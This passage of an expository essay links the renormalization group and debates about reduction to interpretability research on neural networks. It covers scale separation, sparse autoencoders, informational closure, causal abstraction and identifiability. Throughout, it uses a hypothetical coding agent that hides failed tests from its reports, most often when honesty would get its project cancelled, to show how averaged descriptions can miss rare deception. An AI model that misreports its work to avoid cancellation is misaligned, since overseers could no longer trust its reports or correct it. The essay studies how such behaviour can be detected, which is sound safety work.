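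Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, raises a different objection to Batterman. He argues that these explanations work in a familiar way, by identifying what the different systems have in common. On this view, a fluid and a uniaxial magnet behave alike because they have the same dimension and symmetry. Batterman agrees that the systems share these features, but replies that we still need to explain why these are the features that matter.

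Batterman and Reutlinger are both partly right. The calculation that picks out dimension and symmetry identifies features that water and a magnet share, as Reutlinger says. But merely saying that both are three-dimensional would not explain why they have the same exponent, since they presumably have many other things in common. Reutlinger's and Batterman's accounts seem to describe two results of the same calculation, and neither result rules out reduction.

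### The argument from infinite limits

A more technical argument against reduction starts from the *correlation length*, roughly the distance over which spins or molecules influence one another. Each step of coarse-graining divides this length by *b*, because it enlarges the unit of measurement. At a fixed point the length must stay the same, so it is either zero or infinite. It is zero at the chain's fixed point at *K* = 0, but infinite at the fixed points that explain critical behaviour. Only an infinite system can have an infinite correlation length, and real magnets and kettles of water are finite.

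Margaret Morrison concludes that the explanation does not reduce to the physics of the parts. Saatsi and Reutlinger quote her as saying that "the fixed point itself requires the limit" and that what happens in finite systems is in many ways irrelevant. She also holds that the renormalization group provides physical information and is not only a tool for calculating.

The limit also comes up in the definition of a phase transition. Physicists usually define one as a point where the free energy, from which they calculate magnetisation and similar quantities, stops being a smooth function. They calculate a finite magnet's free energy from a sum of finitely many smooth terms, so it is always smooth. Under this definition, real systems such as boiling water never undergo a phase transition, because they are finite too.

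Butterfield and Bouatta respond by treating phase transitions as Butterfield treated the roulette wheel. The abrupt change follows from statistical mechanics when the number of particles, *N*, goes to infinity, and a large finite system already shows a weaker version of it. For example, suppose someone slowly reverses the external field on a magnet below its critical temperature. The more spins the magnet has, the more steeply its magnetisation switches from down to up. With enough spins the switch looks instantaneous, though still smooth.

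They add that a finite system stops behaving like an infinite one if it gets close enough to its critical point. As the correlation length approaches the size of the sample, peaks that would be infinitely high in an infinite system remain finite. This is hard to observe. If a fluid's correlation length is 0.3 nanometres, about the distance between molecules, when |τ| is 1, and grows as |τ|^(−ν), it reaches one centimetre only when the temperature is within about a trillionth of its critical value. Further from the critical temperature, the fluid behaves almost as if it were infinite.

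To allow that a finite kettle of water can boil, they adopt Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if its free energy would stop being smooth in the infinite limit. One can also require *N* to be large, which excludes systems such as four spins in a square. This makes it slightly vague which systems have phase transitions, but no more of a problem than the vagueness already in the word "boil".

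None of this shows that the fixed points themselves are compatible with reduction, and Saatsi and Reutlinger complain that earlier defenders of reduction did not address this. They accept, for the sake of argument, that nobody can explain universality without referring to fixed points. Some philosophers hold that we should believe in whatever our best explanations require. If they are right, we seem to be committed to something that no finite collection of molecules could have.

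Their answer relies on James Woodward's theory of explanation, in which explaining something means showing what it depends on, and so how it would have been different if other things had been different. The renormalization group supports several statements of this kind. A magnet would belong to another universality class if it were two-dimensional, if its order parameter had a different symmetry, or if its interactions had a sufficiently different range. But the explanation does not involve asking what would happen if the fixed point were different. Saatsi and Reutlinger conclude that the exponents depend on features of finite systems, and that the fixed point is an indispensable instrument for finding out how. Norton similarly calls fixed points "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties".

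The rebuttal works well against the claim that critical phenomena involve something beyond the molecules, though someone who rejects this theory of explanation could resist it. The rebuttal does not settle whether a purely molecular account would explain as much. Saatsi and Reutlinger leave that question open, but they warn that irreducibility in this weaker sense may be too common to be interesting. For example, nobody could cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk. The explanation is how many bridges met at each piece of land, and it is not clear how to state that in terms of the bridges' atoms.

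### Reducing the explanation without replacing it

In *Universality Reduced*, Franklin (2019) argues that the renormalization-group explanation is reducible. He considers an explanation reducible if lower-level facts account for each dependency it relies on and justify leaving out the details it omits. He argues that we should still keep the renormalization-group explanation, because higher-level explanations are often simpler, more robust and more widely applicable than lower-level ones.

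The explanation of universality leaves out details by assuming that a system at its critical point is scale-invariant, meaning that it looks the same at every magnification. Franklin tries to explain this scale invariance in terms of molecules. In an ordinary boiling liquid, breaking the bonds between molecules takes extra energy, the latent heat. At the critical point the molecules already have enough energy, so the latent heat is zero. The fluid also becomes extremely compressible, and nothing prevents a bubble from growing. It therefore contains bubbles of all sizes up to that of the container, and these bubbles scatter light and can turn a clear fluid milky white. Patches of aligned spins in a magnet behave similarly. When fluctuations extend over so many molecules, the details of each molecule make little difference.

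A real fluid is scale-invariant only at sizes well above a single molecule and below its container. Franklin treats perfect scale invariance as an approximation that makes the mathematics manageable. He also allows that fluids and magnets may become scale-invariant through different processes, but in both cases the details that distinguish them stop making a difference.

This account is plausible but incomplete. Franklin describes the argument as heuristic and says a quantitative version would be difficult. The argument relies on the latent heat vanishing and the compressibility becoming infinite, which are both facts about the fluid as a whole that someone would still have to derive from its molecules. He also assumes that the shared features, dimension and symmetry, are reducible.

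Batterman objects to the version of the renormalization group that Franklin uses. That version starts from an energy function written in terms of the order parameter, with the symmetry already built in and many molecular details removed. Batterman thinks this starting point assumes the universality it is supposed to explain, and that only calculations from individual spins or molecules can justify it. If he is right, a complete explanation needs more bottom-up work, which is an unexpected conclusion for an argument against reduction.

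### Autonomy as conditional irrelevance

For Fodor, a science was autonomous if it did not reduce to a lower-level one. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, uses the word differently. He calls a theory autonomous to the extent that it can explain what it sets out to explain without information from another theory. He makes this precise with the idea of *conditional irrelevance*. Let *E* be the outcome to be explained, *U* the higher-level variables and *L* the lower-level ones. *L* is irrelevant to *E*, conditional on *U*, if:

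- changing *L* can make a difference to *E*, and so can changing *U*;
- once the values of *U* are fixed, any further change in *L* that is compatible with those values makes no difference to *E*.

In the spin chain, for example, removing a spin with unequal couplings K₁ and K₂ on either side leaves its neighbors with a coupling K′ given by tanh K′ = tanh K₁ × tanh K₂. Couplings of 1 and 1 give a K′ of 0.66, and so do couplings of 0.8 and 1.35. Let *E* be how often the two outer spins agree. Changing either original coupling on its own would change *E*, but once we know K′, it makes no difference which pair produced it. If *E* is instead how often the middle spin agrees with the one to its left, K′ is not enough to determine it, because *E* is 88% when the coupling between those two spins is 1 and 83% when it is 0.8.

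Autonomy in this sense is therefore relative to what one wants to explain. For example, the classical theory of thin gases explains a good deal without quantum mechanics, but it gets their specific heats wrong. Autonomy is also a matter of degree. Woodward's main example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Given a fluid's pressure, density and velocity, the equations need almost nothing from molecular physics except a value for the viscosity, which differs between water and oil.

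Woodward uses the same point to answer an objection to multiple realization. In one experiment, researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from their eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, but they differed from ordinary ferrets on some fine visual tasks. Because of this difference, Polger and Shapiro deny that the two groups have the same ability with different realizations. Woodward replies that we should expect some effects to differ, just as water and oil differ in viscosity. It remains puzzling, and worth explaining, that such different brain tissue can perform many of the same tasks.

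Whether a theory is autonomous in Woodward's sense is largely independent of whether it is reducible. Fluid mechanics can be mostly autonomous even if molecular theory can explain why it works. If every psychological property were identical to a neural one, psychology would be reducible but also trivially autonomous, because its laws would already contain everything in the corresponding neural laws.

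Multiple realization does not guarantee autonomy either. Woodward imagines that the laws of everyday psychology hold both for humans and for Martians with silicon brains, but in each case only when the brain is in one very particular condition. The laws would be multiply realized, but the slightest change in wiring or chemistry would break them. Anyone who used them would need to know the details of both kinds of brain to tell when they applied. For psychology to be autonomous, its laws must survive the changes that brains normally undergo, such as the death of individual neurons.

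Woodward asks whether conditional irrelevance captures at least part of what physicists mean when they call a coupling irrelevant. The two ideas are close but not the same. Conditional irrelevance concerns one outcome and a chosen set of higher-level variables. Physicists call a coupling irrelevant if its effects shrink as the scale increases, so it may still have a small effect at any finite scale. Woodward's definition also does not include a method for finding the higher-level variables. The renormalization group provides one for certain problems in physics, and Woodward leaves open whether other methods could find such variables elsewhere.

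## Whether neural networks have separable scales

Safety researchers want to describe a neural network as the Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid, with a manageable number of variables and some assurance that the details they leave out cannot change the behaviour they care about. Such a description requires a *separation of scales*, in which fine detail can vary without changing a chosen large-scale quantity by more than a stated amount.

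Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, set out a research programme for finding such separations. They think the renormalization group is a source of useful questions about networks, and that tools based on it might eventually come with guarantees. They do not claim that networks obey it in the strict sense that magnets do.

### What a scheme takes in and returns

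Greenspan and colleagues call it *implicit* renormalization when a network coarse-grains information by itself, during training or in use. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. At high noise levels only the overall composition is visible, and edges and textures appear as the noise falls, so the noise level acts as a scale. Language models also track some things that stay the same for pages, such as the topic and the speaker, and others that change with every word. But nobody trains them on an explicit series of scales, and they may have several candidate scales at once.

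*Explicit* renormalization is something a researcher does to a finished network, for instance by grouping its neurons or keeping only its strongest directions. Ideally, the researcher would discard only distinctions that the network itself treats as noise. For the coding agent, an explicit scheme would take in:

- a set of features, such as directions in the agent's activations;
- a scale for ordering them from coarse to fine, with a cutoff;
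- an observable, such as the probability that the report mentions a failed test;
- an error budget, such as 0.001.

It would return a smaller set of features, a ranking of their relevance to the observable, and a bound on how much the discarded features can matter. The bound is the main attraction for safety. If *c* stands for the features the researcher keeps, *d* for everything else and *X* for the observable, the guarantee has this form:

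|X(c, d + δ) − X(c, d)| ≤ ε, for every permitted change δ

In words, once we know *c*, no disturbance confined to the discarded part can change *X* by more than ε. This resembles Woodward's conditional irrelevance, except that it allows differences of up to ε. Greenspan and colleagues want the condition to cover improbable and potentially catastrophic disturbances, including adversarial ones. They consider a weaker, probabilistic version more achievable. Whether either version holds depends heavily on which changes are permitted, since a large enough change to almost any part of a network will alter its output.

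Current tools provide no such bound. Even if a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well, that does not limit how much harm the part it fails to reconstruct could do.

### Distance, scale and fixed points

In a magnet, it is obvious which spins to average together, because spins mostly interact with their neighbours. In a network, "near" could refer to adjacent words, inputs the network treats alike, or related topics in its training data. Distance in the text is a poor guide to what interacts, since attention can connect a word to one thousands of words earlier. Greenspan and colleagues warn that if researchers choose a measure of distance that does not match how a network's parts interact, the coarse description may be as tangled as the original. Even for spins on a square grid, an exact calculation that removes alternate spins produces long-range interactions, and discarding those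 makes the result inexact.

It is just as unclear how to define scale in a neural network. Physicists measure scale as length or energy and rescale their units after each step. The quantities in a network have no units, and Greenspan and colleagues say the principles for rescaling them are unknown. They expect researchers to find a suitable scale by experiment, perhaps by combining several.

They also see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points that explain universality in physics. If researchers kept coarse-graining a network, it would probably become meaningless noise, much as the spin chain ends up with independent spins at *K* = 0. Researchers would therefore have to stop at the scale of the behaviour they wanted to explain.

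An earlier attempt shows that finding a fixed point is not enough. In *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, Gong and Xia (2022) fed a chain of Ising spins into a network and defined a coupling for its outputs. They proved that training drives this coupling to zero. Coarse-graining also drives the chain's own coupling to zero, so they concluded that training is equivalent to renormalization. But the proof assumes that the optimal weights are all zero. A network with those weights outputs 0.5 whatever the input, so it has learned nothing about the spins, and the two procedures agree only in that both remove all structure.

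If neural networks lack fixed points, a result about one network might not carry over to a whole class of networks, whereas a critical exponent can apply to both fluids and magnets. The guarantee above could still hold, because it concerns only one network, one observable and one cutoff.

### Feature splitting

Researchers can adjust something like the resolution of a sparse autoencoder by changing the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary might contain a single feature for "scientist". In a larger dictionary trained on the same activations, that feature may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this *feature splitting* to the way a finer-grained physical description separates quantities that had looked identical.

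The comparison is limited because when a physicist replaces nine spins with one, the new spin is by definition a function of the nine, whereas two separately trained dictionaries have no such relation. A general feature in the larger dictionary can also stop responding to cases that a more specific feature handles, which researchers call absorption. For example, a "scientist" feature might not respond to Einstein because a separate feature does. Greenspan and colleagues accept that the true scale is probably more complicated than the size of the dictionary.

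*Matryoshka* sparse autoencoders address part of this problem by training nested dictionaries of increasing size together. The smallest dictionaries learn coarse features, and the larger ones add finer features. Another type of autoencoder repeatedly picks the feature that best explains the activations and subtracts it. It also tends to find coarser features first. Greenspan and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the coarse-to-fine order belongs to the network. But the order may partly reflect the methods, since both favour features that account for a large part of the activations.

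For the coding agent, a feature for "a test has failed" might split into "an assertion failed", "the test timed out" and "the failure is in someone else's code". The split does not matter for honesty if the agent reports all three kinds of failure equally often. But if it tends to omit timeouts, a researcher who looks only at the coarse feature will miss this.

### Where coarse descriptions already work

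Researchers can already describe some aspects of networks without tracking individual weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples and argues that they amount to an emerging "learning mechanics", a physics of how networks train.

The most complete example comes from networks whose layers are extremely wide. With a common choice of starting weights, each weight in such a network hardly moves during training, though together the tiny changes alter the output substantially. The training then depends on a single function, the *neural tangent kernel*:

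K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here *f* is the network's output and ∇ gives its rate of change with respect to each weight at the start of training. The kernel measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. It divides what the network is learning into components, each with an eigenvalue λ. When training minimises squared error in small steps, the error in each component shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where *t* is training time in suitable units. At *t* = 5, a component with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95%. A researcher can ignore components with very small eigenvalues because the network has barely begun to learn them.

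Greenspan and colleagues describe work by Jessica Howard and others that applies the renormalization group itself to a closely related kernel. In Howard and her collaborators' calculation, a component is unlearnable if its eigenvalue is far below the noise in the data divided by the number of training examples. They removed the unlearnable components a few at a time, and each removal slightly changed the effective noise for the remaining components. On many real datasets, the result can predict how the average error falls as the amount of data grows. The calculation has all the parts of a scheme, since the eigenvalue is the scale, the amount of data is the cutoff and the mean squared error is the observable.

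These "lazy" networks hardly change their internal representations during training, so they do not learn features in the sense that interpretability researchers care about. Shrinking the final layer's weights more strongly as the width grows produces "rich" networks, which learn features even at infinite width. The theory of rich networks is harder and less complete, but developers can use it to scale the learning rate (the size of each training step) so that a value tuned on a small model also works on a large one.

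*Neural scaling laws* are coarser still. Within a family of similar models, the test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new data, follows a power law in the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power used to train it. If the exponent for size were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have a loss about 21% lower. Researchers find these exponents by fitting them to experimental results, and Simon and colleagues say no theory can yet reliably predict them across realistic settings. Scaling laws therefore resemble the gas law before anyone had derived it from the motion of molecules.

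| Coarse description | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Kernel of a very wide "lazy" network | Average test error, and which parts of a task it learns first |
| Theory of very wide "rich" networks | How to carry a learning rate over from a small model to a large one |
| Neural scaling laws | Test loss, from size, data and computing power |

None of these quantities is a disposition that matters for alignment. A model's test loss is an average over many predictions, few of which involve honesty. Two coding agents could have the same loss even if only one conceals failed tests. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they place their own subject farthest from psychology. They also say that the field's main aim is to predict average behaviour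 accurately, whereas Greenspan and colleagues want bounds on the worst case.

Learning mechanics could still help indirectly. Simon and colleagues hope it will show when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as that features correspond to directions. That would help justify a bridge law for honesty, but researchers would still have to find the law by other means.

### When a coarse description is self-contained

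If someone proposed a coarse description of an agent's honesty, we would need a way to tell whether it left out anything important. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) offer one based on an analogy with ordinary software. When a program runs the command c = a + b, the value of *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b* but not on the spins of the electrons in the computer's transistors. They look for levels in natural systems that are self-contained in the same way.

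Let *X* be the complete fine-grained state of a system, *Y* a coarse description calculated from it, and Y_next the coarse description one step later. In its simplest form, *informational closure* requires that

I(Y_next; X | Y) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much learning *X* would improve a prediction of Y_next for someone who already knows *Y*. If it is zero, the fine details do not improve the prediction.

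For example, suppose *Y* records that a test has failed, *X* also records whether the failure appears in the middle or at the end of the log, and the next coarse state is whether the report mentions the failure. If the agent mentions 95% of failures in both positions, the description is closed. If it mentions 91% of failures in the middle and 99% of those at the end, and both positions are equally common, the overall rate is still 95%, but knowing the position adds 0.028 bits of information about whether the report mentions the failure. The 95% figure will also be wrong for a project whose failures mostly appear in the middle. A researcher could restore closure by adding the position to *Y*.

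Rosas and colleagues also give a systematic way to find the distinctions that matter. They group all the fine-grained histories that lead to the same predictions about the coarse future, then do the same using only coarse histories. Comparing the two groupings shows what the coarse description misses.

This kind of closure concerns how a system behaves when no one intervenes on it. Rosas and colleagues define a separate *causal* closure for interventions, in which setting the coarse variables is enough to guarantee particular coarse outcomes. The difference matters for safety because a description that predicts an agent perfectly in normal use may fail when an attacker changes the details it omits.

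Rosas and colleagues apply their framework to systems such as spin models, random walks and simulated neural memories, but not to language models. In later work, Greenspan and colleagues report that certain symmetries are sufficient for self-contained levels to exist, which helps explain why magnetisation is such a good coarse variable. In a uniform magnet, shifting or rotating the whole pattern of spins makes no difference. A trained network generally lacks symmetries of this kind. Swapping the activations of two neurons without changing the weights will usually change the output, so simple counts and averages of activations are unlikely to be closed.

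### A small direction with a large effect

Researchers often simplify activations by keeping the directions in which they vary most, a method called principal component analysis. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a network has two independent activations, h₁ with a variance of 1 and h₂ with a variance of 0.0001, and its output is

y = h₁ + 100 h₂

Variances of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by 100 multiplies its variance by 10,000. The variance of the output is therefore 1 + 10,000 × 0.0001 = 2. A researcher who drops h₂ loses 0.01% of the variance in the activations but half the variance in the output.

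Each activation's relevance to *y* is its variance times its squared weight, which is 1 for both. The guarantee from earlier in this section performs even worse than the average. A change of size *r* in h₂ changes the output by 100*r*, so an error budget of 0.1 permits changes of at most 0.001, a tenth of h₂'s standard deviation.

Something similar happens in real models. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only 8 of GPT-2's 768 directions, which accounted for about 95% of the variance between its middle layers. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions and about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145.

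*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer, and that removing the variation along them barely reduces the model's performance. Quemy also pushed the activations a fixed distance in various directions and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Pushing along the eight highest-variance directions moved the probabilities by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.56 for random directions. Pushing along eight directions chosen for their effect on the output moved them by 6.0.

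Part of GPT-2's lopsided variance comes from the first position in each text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that leaving out this position cuts the top direction's share from about 97% to 4%. In Pythia-160M, the share falls only from 92% to 88%. The mismatch between variance and effect is also not universal, since Quemy found that choosing directions by either measure gave similar results in the final layers of a Pythia model and three Qwen models. But all six models he tested needed 70–90% of their directions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal, and the number needed fell smoothly, with no obvious cutoff.

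This is discouraging for finding a small set of features relevant to predicting every next word, but other observables need much less. Quemy estimated GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word from about six coordinates. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that one kind of probe performed almost as well on the 64 highest-variance directions as on the full activations. A probe for "a test has failed" might also need few directions. That would not show that the agent's reports depend only on those directions, so a scheme has to measure a direction's relevance by its effect on the reports.

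### Whether rare harmful acts behave like averages

An observable of the right kind can still hide large errors if it is an average. The agent described earlier was honest about 99.82% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time in the one-in-a-thousand cases where honesty would get the project cancelled. If a researcher discards the feature that detects a threatened cancellation and treats every case as ordinary, the coarse description predicts an honesty rate of 99.9%. This is wrong by only 0.0008 overall, which is within a budget of 0.001, but by about 80 percentage points in the cancellation cases.

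Informational closure has the same weakness when it holds only approximately. Knowing whether cancellation is threatened adds only about 0.007 bits to a prediction of the agent's honesty, because these threats are rare. That is a quarter of what the position in the log added in the earlier example, although the gap in behaviour is ten times as large. Exact closure would rule out any such gap, but researchers working with samples can only estimate how close the figure is to zero.

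Physicists can usually rely on averages because pressure and magnetisation add up contributions from a huge number of similar parts, whose fluctuations mostly cancel. The share of failed tests that an agent mentions over a million sessions is also an average, and a coarse description may predict it well. But the decision to conceal a particular failure might depend on a single feature that is almost always inactive, and the rest of the network may not cancel its effect.

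Quemy's results show a harmless version of this problem. The typical prediction stayed close to the original with 8 coordinates for the most common quarter of words, but needed more than 128 for the rarest quarter. A description that looks adequate for most words can therefore fail on rare ones. Rare harmful acts differ from rare words, but there is no obvious reason to expect the acts to be easier to preserve.

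Greenspan and colleagues recognise the danger. They use the physicists' term *dangerously irrelevant* for a feature that shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a definite effect on large-scale behaviour, and they recommend choosing observables that would expose such features. For the coding agent, the observable could be the lowest probability of an honest report in any situation the claim covers, instead of the average. The feature that detects cancellation would then be highly relevant. But to calculate that minimum, the researcher must either have thought to test cancellations or have a bound that holds for situations nobody has thought of.

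## Testing whether a high-level account matches a network

A high-level description of a network often includes an account of how the network works. For the coding agent, the account might be that it registers whether a test failed, stores the answer, and uses the stored answer when it writes its report. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such an account is true of a network. It is the most exact proposal so far for relating the two levels, because the account must correctly predict what happens even when someone intervenes on the network's internals.

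### What has to match

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general version of the theory, building on work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017 and by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern in 2019. It has four parts:

- The *low-level model*, L, describes the network in full. Its variables are the activations, and a rule calculates each one from earlier ones.
- The *high-level model*, H, is the story written as a short program. Its variables might be "a test failed" and "the report mentions the failure".
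- A map, τ, translates complete states of the network into states of H.
- Another map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on H. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and lets the rules calculate the rest.

H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(outcome of L under i) = outcome of H under ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simple model. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a requirement of this kind. Beckers and Halpern's version also gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap, which identifies where in the network that variable is.

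In Nagel's terms, τ is a set of bridge laws, and the earlier condition φ, which specifies when the agent takes a test to have failed, would be part of τ. Causal abstraction is a stricter test of φ than a matching probe. A probe can read a property from activations that the network never uses. Changing those activations would not affect the output, so the two sides of the equation would differ.

### Swapping one number in a sum

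Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the experiment with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that it first calculates S = a + b, stores S at some location in its activations, and then adds *c*. Correct answers can't confirm this, because every correct method gives the same total. An *interchange intervention* can:

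1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the location that supposedly holds S. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that location with the recorded activations.

The high-level model predicts an answer of 9 + 3 = 12. One such swap is weak evidence, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a location that held a + c or b + c would also lead to 12. Taking the activations from (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish a + b, a + c and b + c.

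| What the location holds | Answer after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | After a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The location that supposedly holds *c* has to pass a separate test. If both locations passed, the results would show what each contributes to the answer. A probe might still read *c* from the activations at the first location, but the swaps would show that the network does not get *c* from there.

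Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, and nobody can try every pair of inputs to a language model. Researchers therefore report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the answer H predicts) / (swaps tried)

In the 2021 experiments, a version of the language model BERT judged how pairs of complicated sentences were logically related and got 88% of a hard set right. Interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the steps of a hand-written logical procedure. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

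This accuracy is an average, so it can hide rare failures, as an average honesty rate can. Beckers and colleagues have proposed scoring an approximate abstraction by its largest mismatch instead. That would suit a safety claim better, but the largest mismatch is much harder to measure than the average.

### Looking in the right coordinates

An account can fail the test because it is wrong, or because the experimenter swapped the wrong thing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two activations:

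h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. We can test the hypothesis that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second by running the network on (0, 1) and replacing h₁ with its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the hypothesis is right, both stored inputs are now 1 and the output should be "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

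The network does store both inputs separately, but not in single neurons. If the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate, and then restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

In *distributed alignment search*, the researcher chooses a high-level model, and a training procedure searches for a rotation that makes the swaps agree with that model as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy this way on two tasks. In one, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, and the high-level variable was whether one word entailed the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

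On closer analysis, the activations that passed this test held the identities of the two words, not a judgment about how they were related. Swapping them still had the predicted effect because replacing both words also replaces whatever follows from them. Similarly, a location in the coding agent that passes as "takes the test to have failed" might only hold a copy of a line from the log, and the agent might not draw any conclusion from it until later, if at all.

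### Many accounts of one network

Different networks can produce the same behaviour in different ways. One network can also fit many accounts. This is a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

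They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

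These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. All the explanations also predict the same outputs for XOR's four basic inputs, so any of them would work for predicting those outputs. The choice between them matters to someone who wants to alter the network or predict how it will handle an unfamiliar input.

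The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging because language models learn a huge number of tasks and may have less spare capacity for each. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network for distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s.

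*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which some of the same researchers wrote, illustrates one cause of the problem with a two-component example. A network copies its input X to both A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the output, so an account that contains only A and an account that contains only B both fit the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest account doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

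Setting A to 1 while X is 0 does help. The network outputs 1, but the account that contains only B predicts 0, so that account is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the account that contains only A, which leaves the account that contains both. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival accounts. The backup mechanisms found in language models suggest that this is a practical problem.

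### When the map does the work

The rotations in distributed alignment search are a restricted kind of map. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction, and there is evidence that networks encode some properties in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

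- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The first four are plausible for most language models, at least approximately. The proof works because the activations at each layer identify the input exactly. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input, calculate whatever the algorithm would have stored, and choose new activations that make the later layers give the predicted answer. With such a map, the same location in the adding network could appear to store a + b, a + c or b + c. Because the map can calculate each of these sums itself, a perfect score would not show that the network calculates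 it.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on a small network that decides whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. Even before the small network was trained, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

They then tested Pythia language models on sentence completions like the earlier one about John and Mary. Their algorithm records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name that has appeared only once. With a complex map, this algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

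Two of the results are less damaging. On the pairs task, an algorithm that only stores the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the maps being too small. On the sentence task, the learned maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. A map can therefore match an algorithm to a network on familiar material even when the match doesn't hold more widely.

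### Explanations of untrained networks

A method that "explains" how a randomly initialised network performs a task must be at fault, because the network has not learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found points in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many points that some matched by chance.

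The paper collects similar results from interpretability, in which other researchers obtained plausible explanations of random networks from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction. Correcting for the number of comparisons, which solved the salmon problem, is not always enough for these methods. Random layers can pass on much of the information in the input, so a probe may find a real pattern that has nothing to do with training.

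The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the original. With *B* copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the original's score, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, *p* is about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

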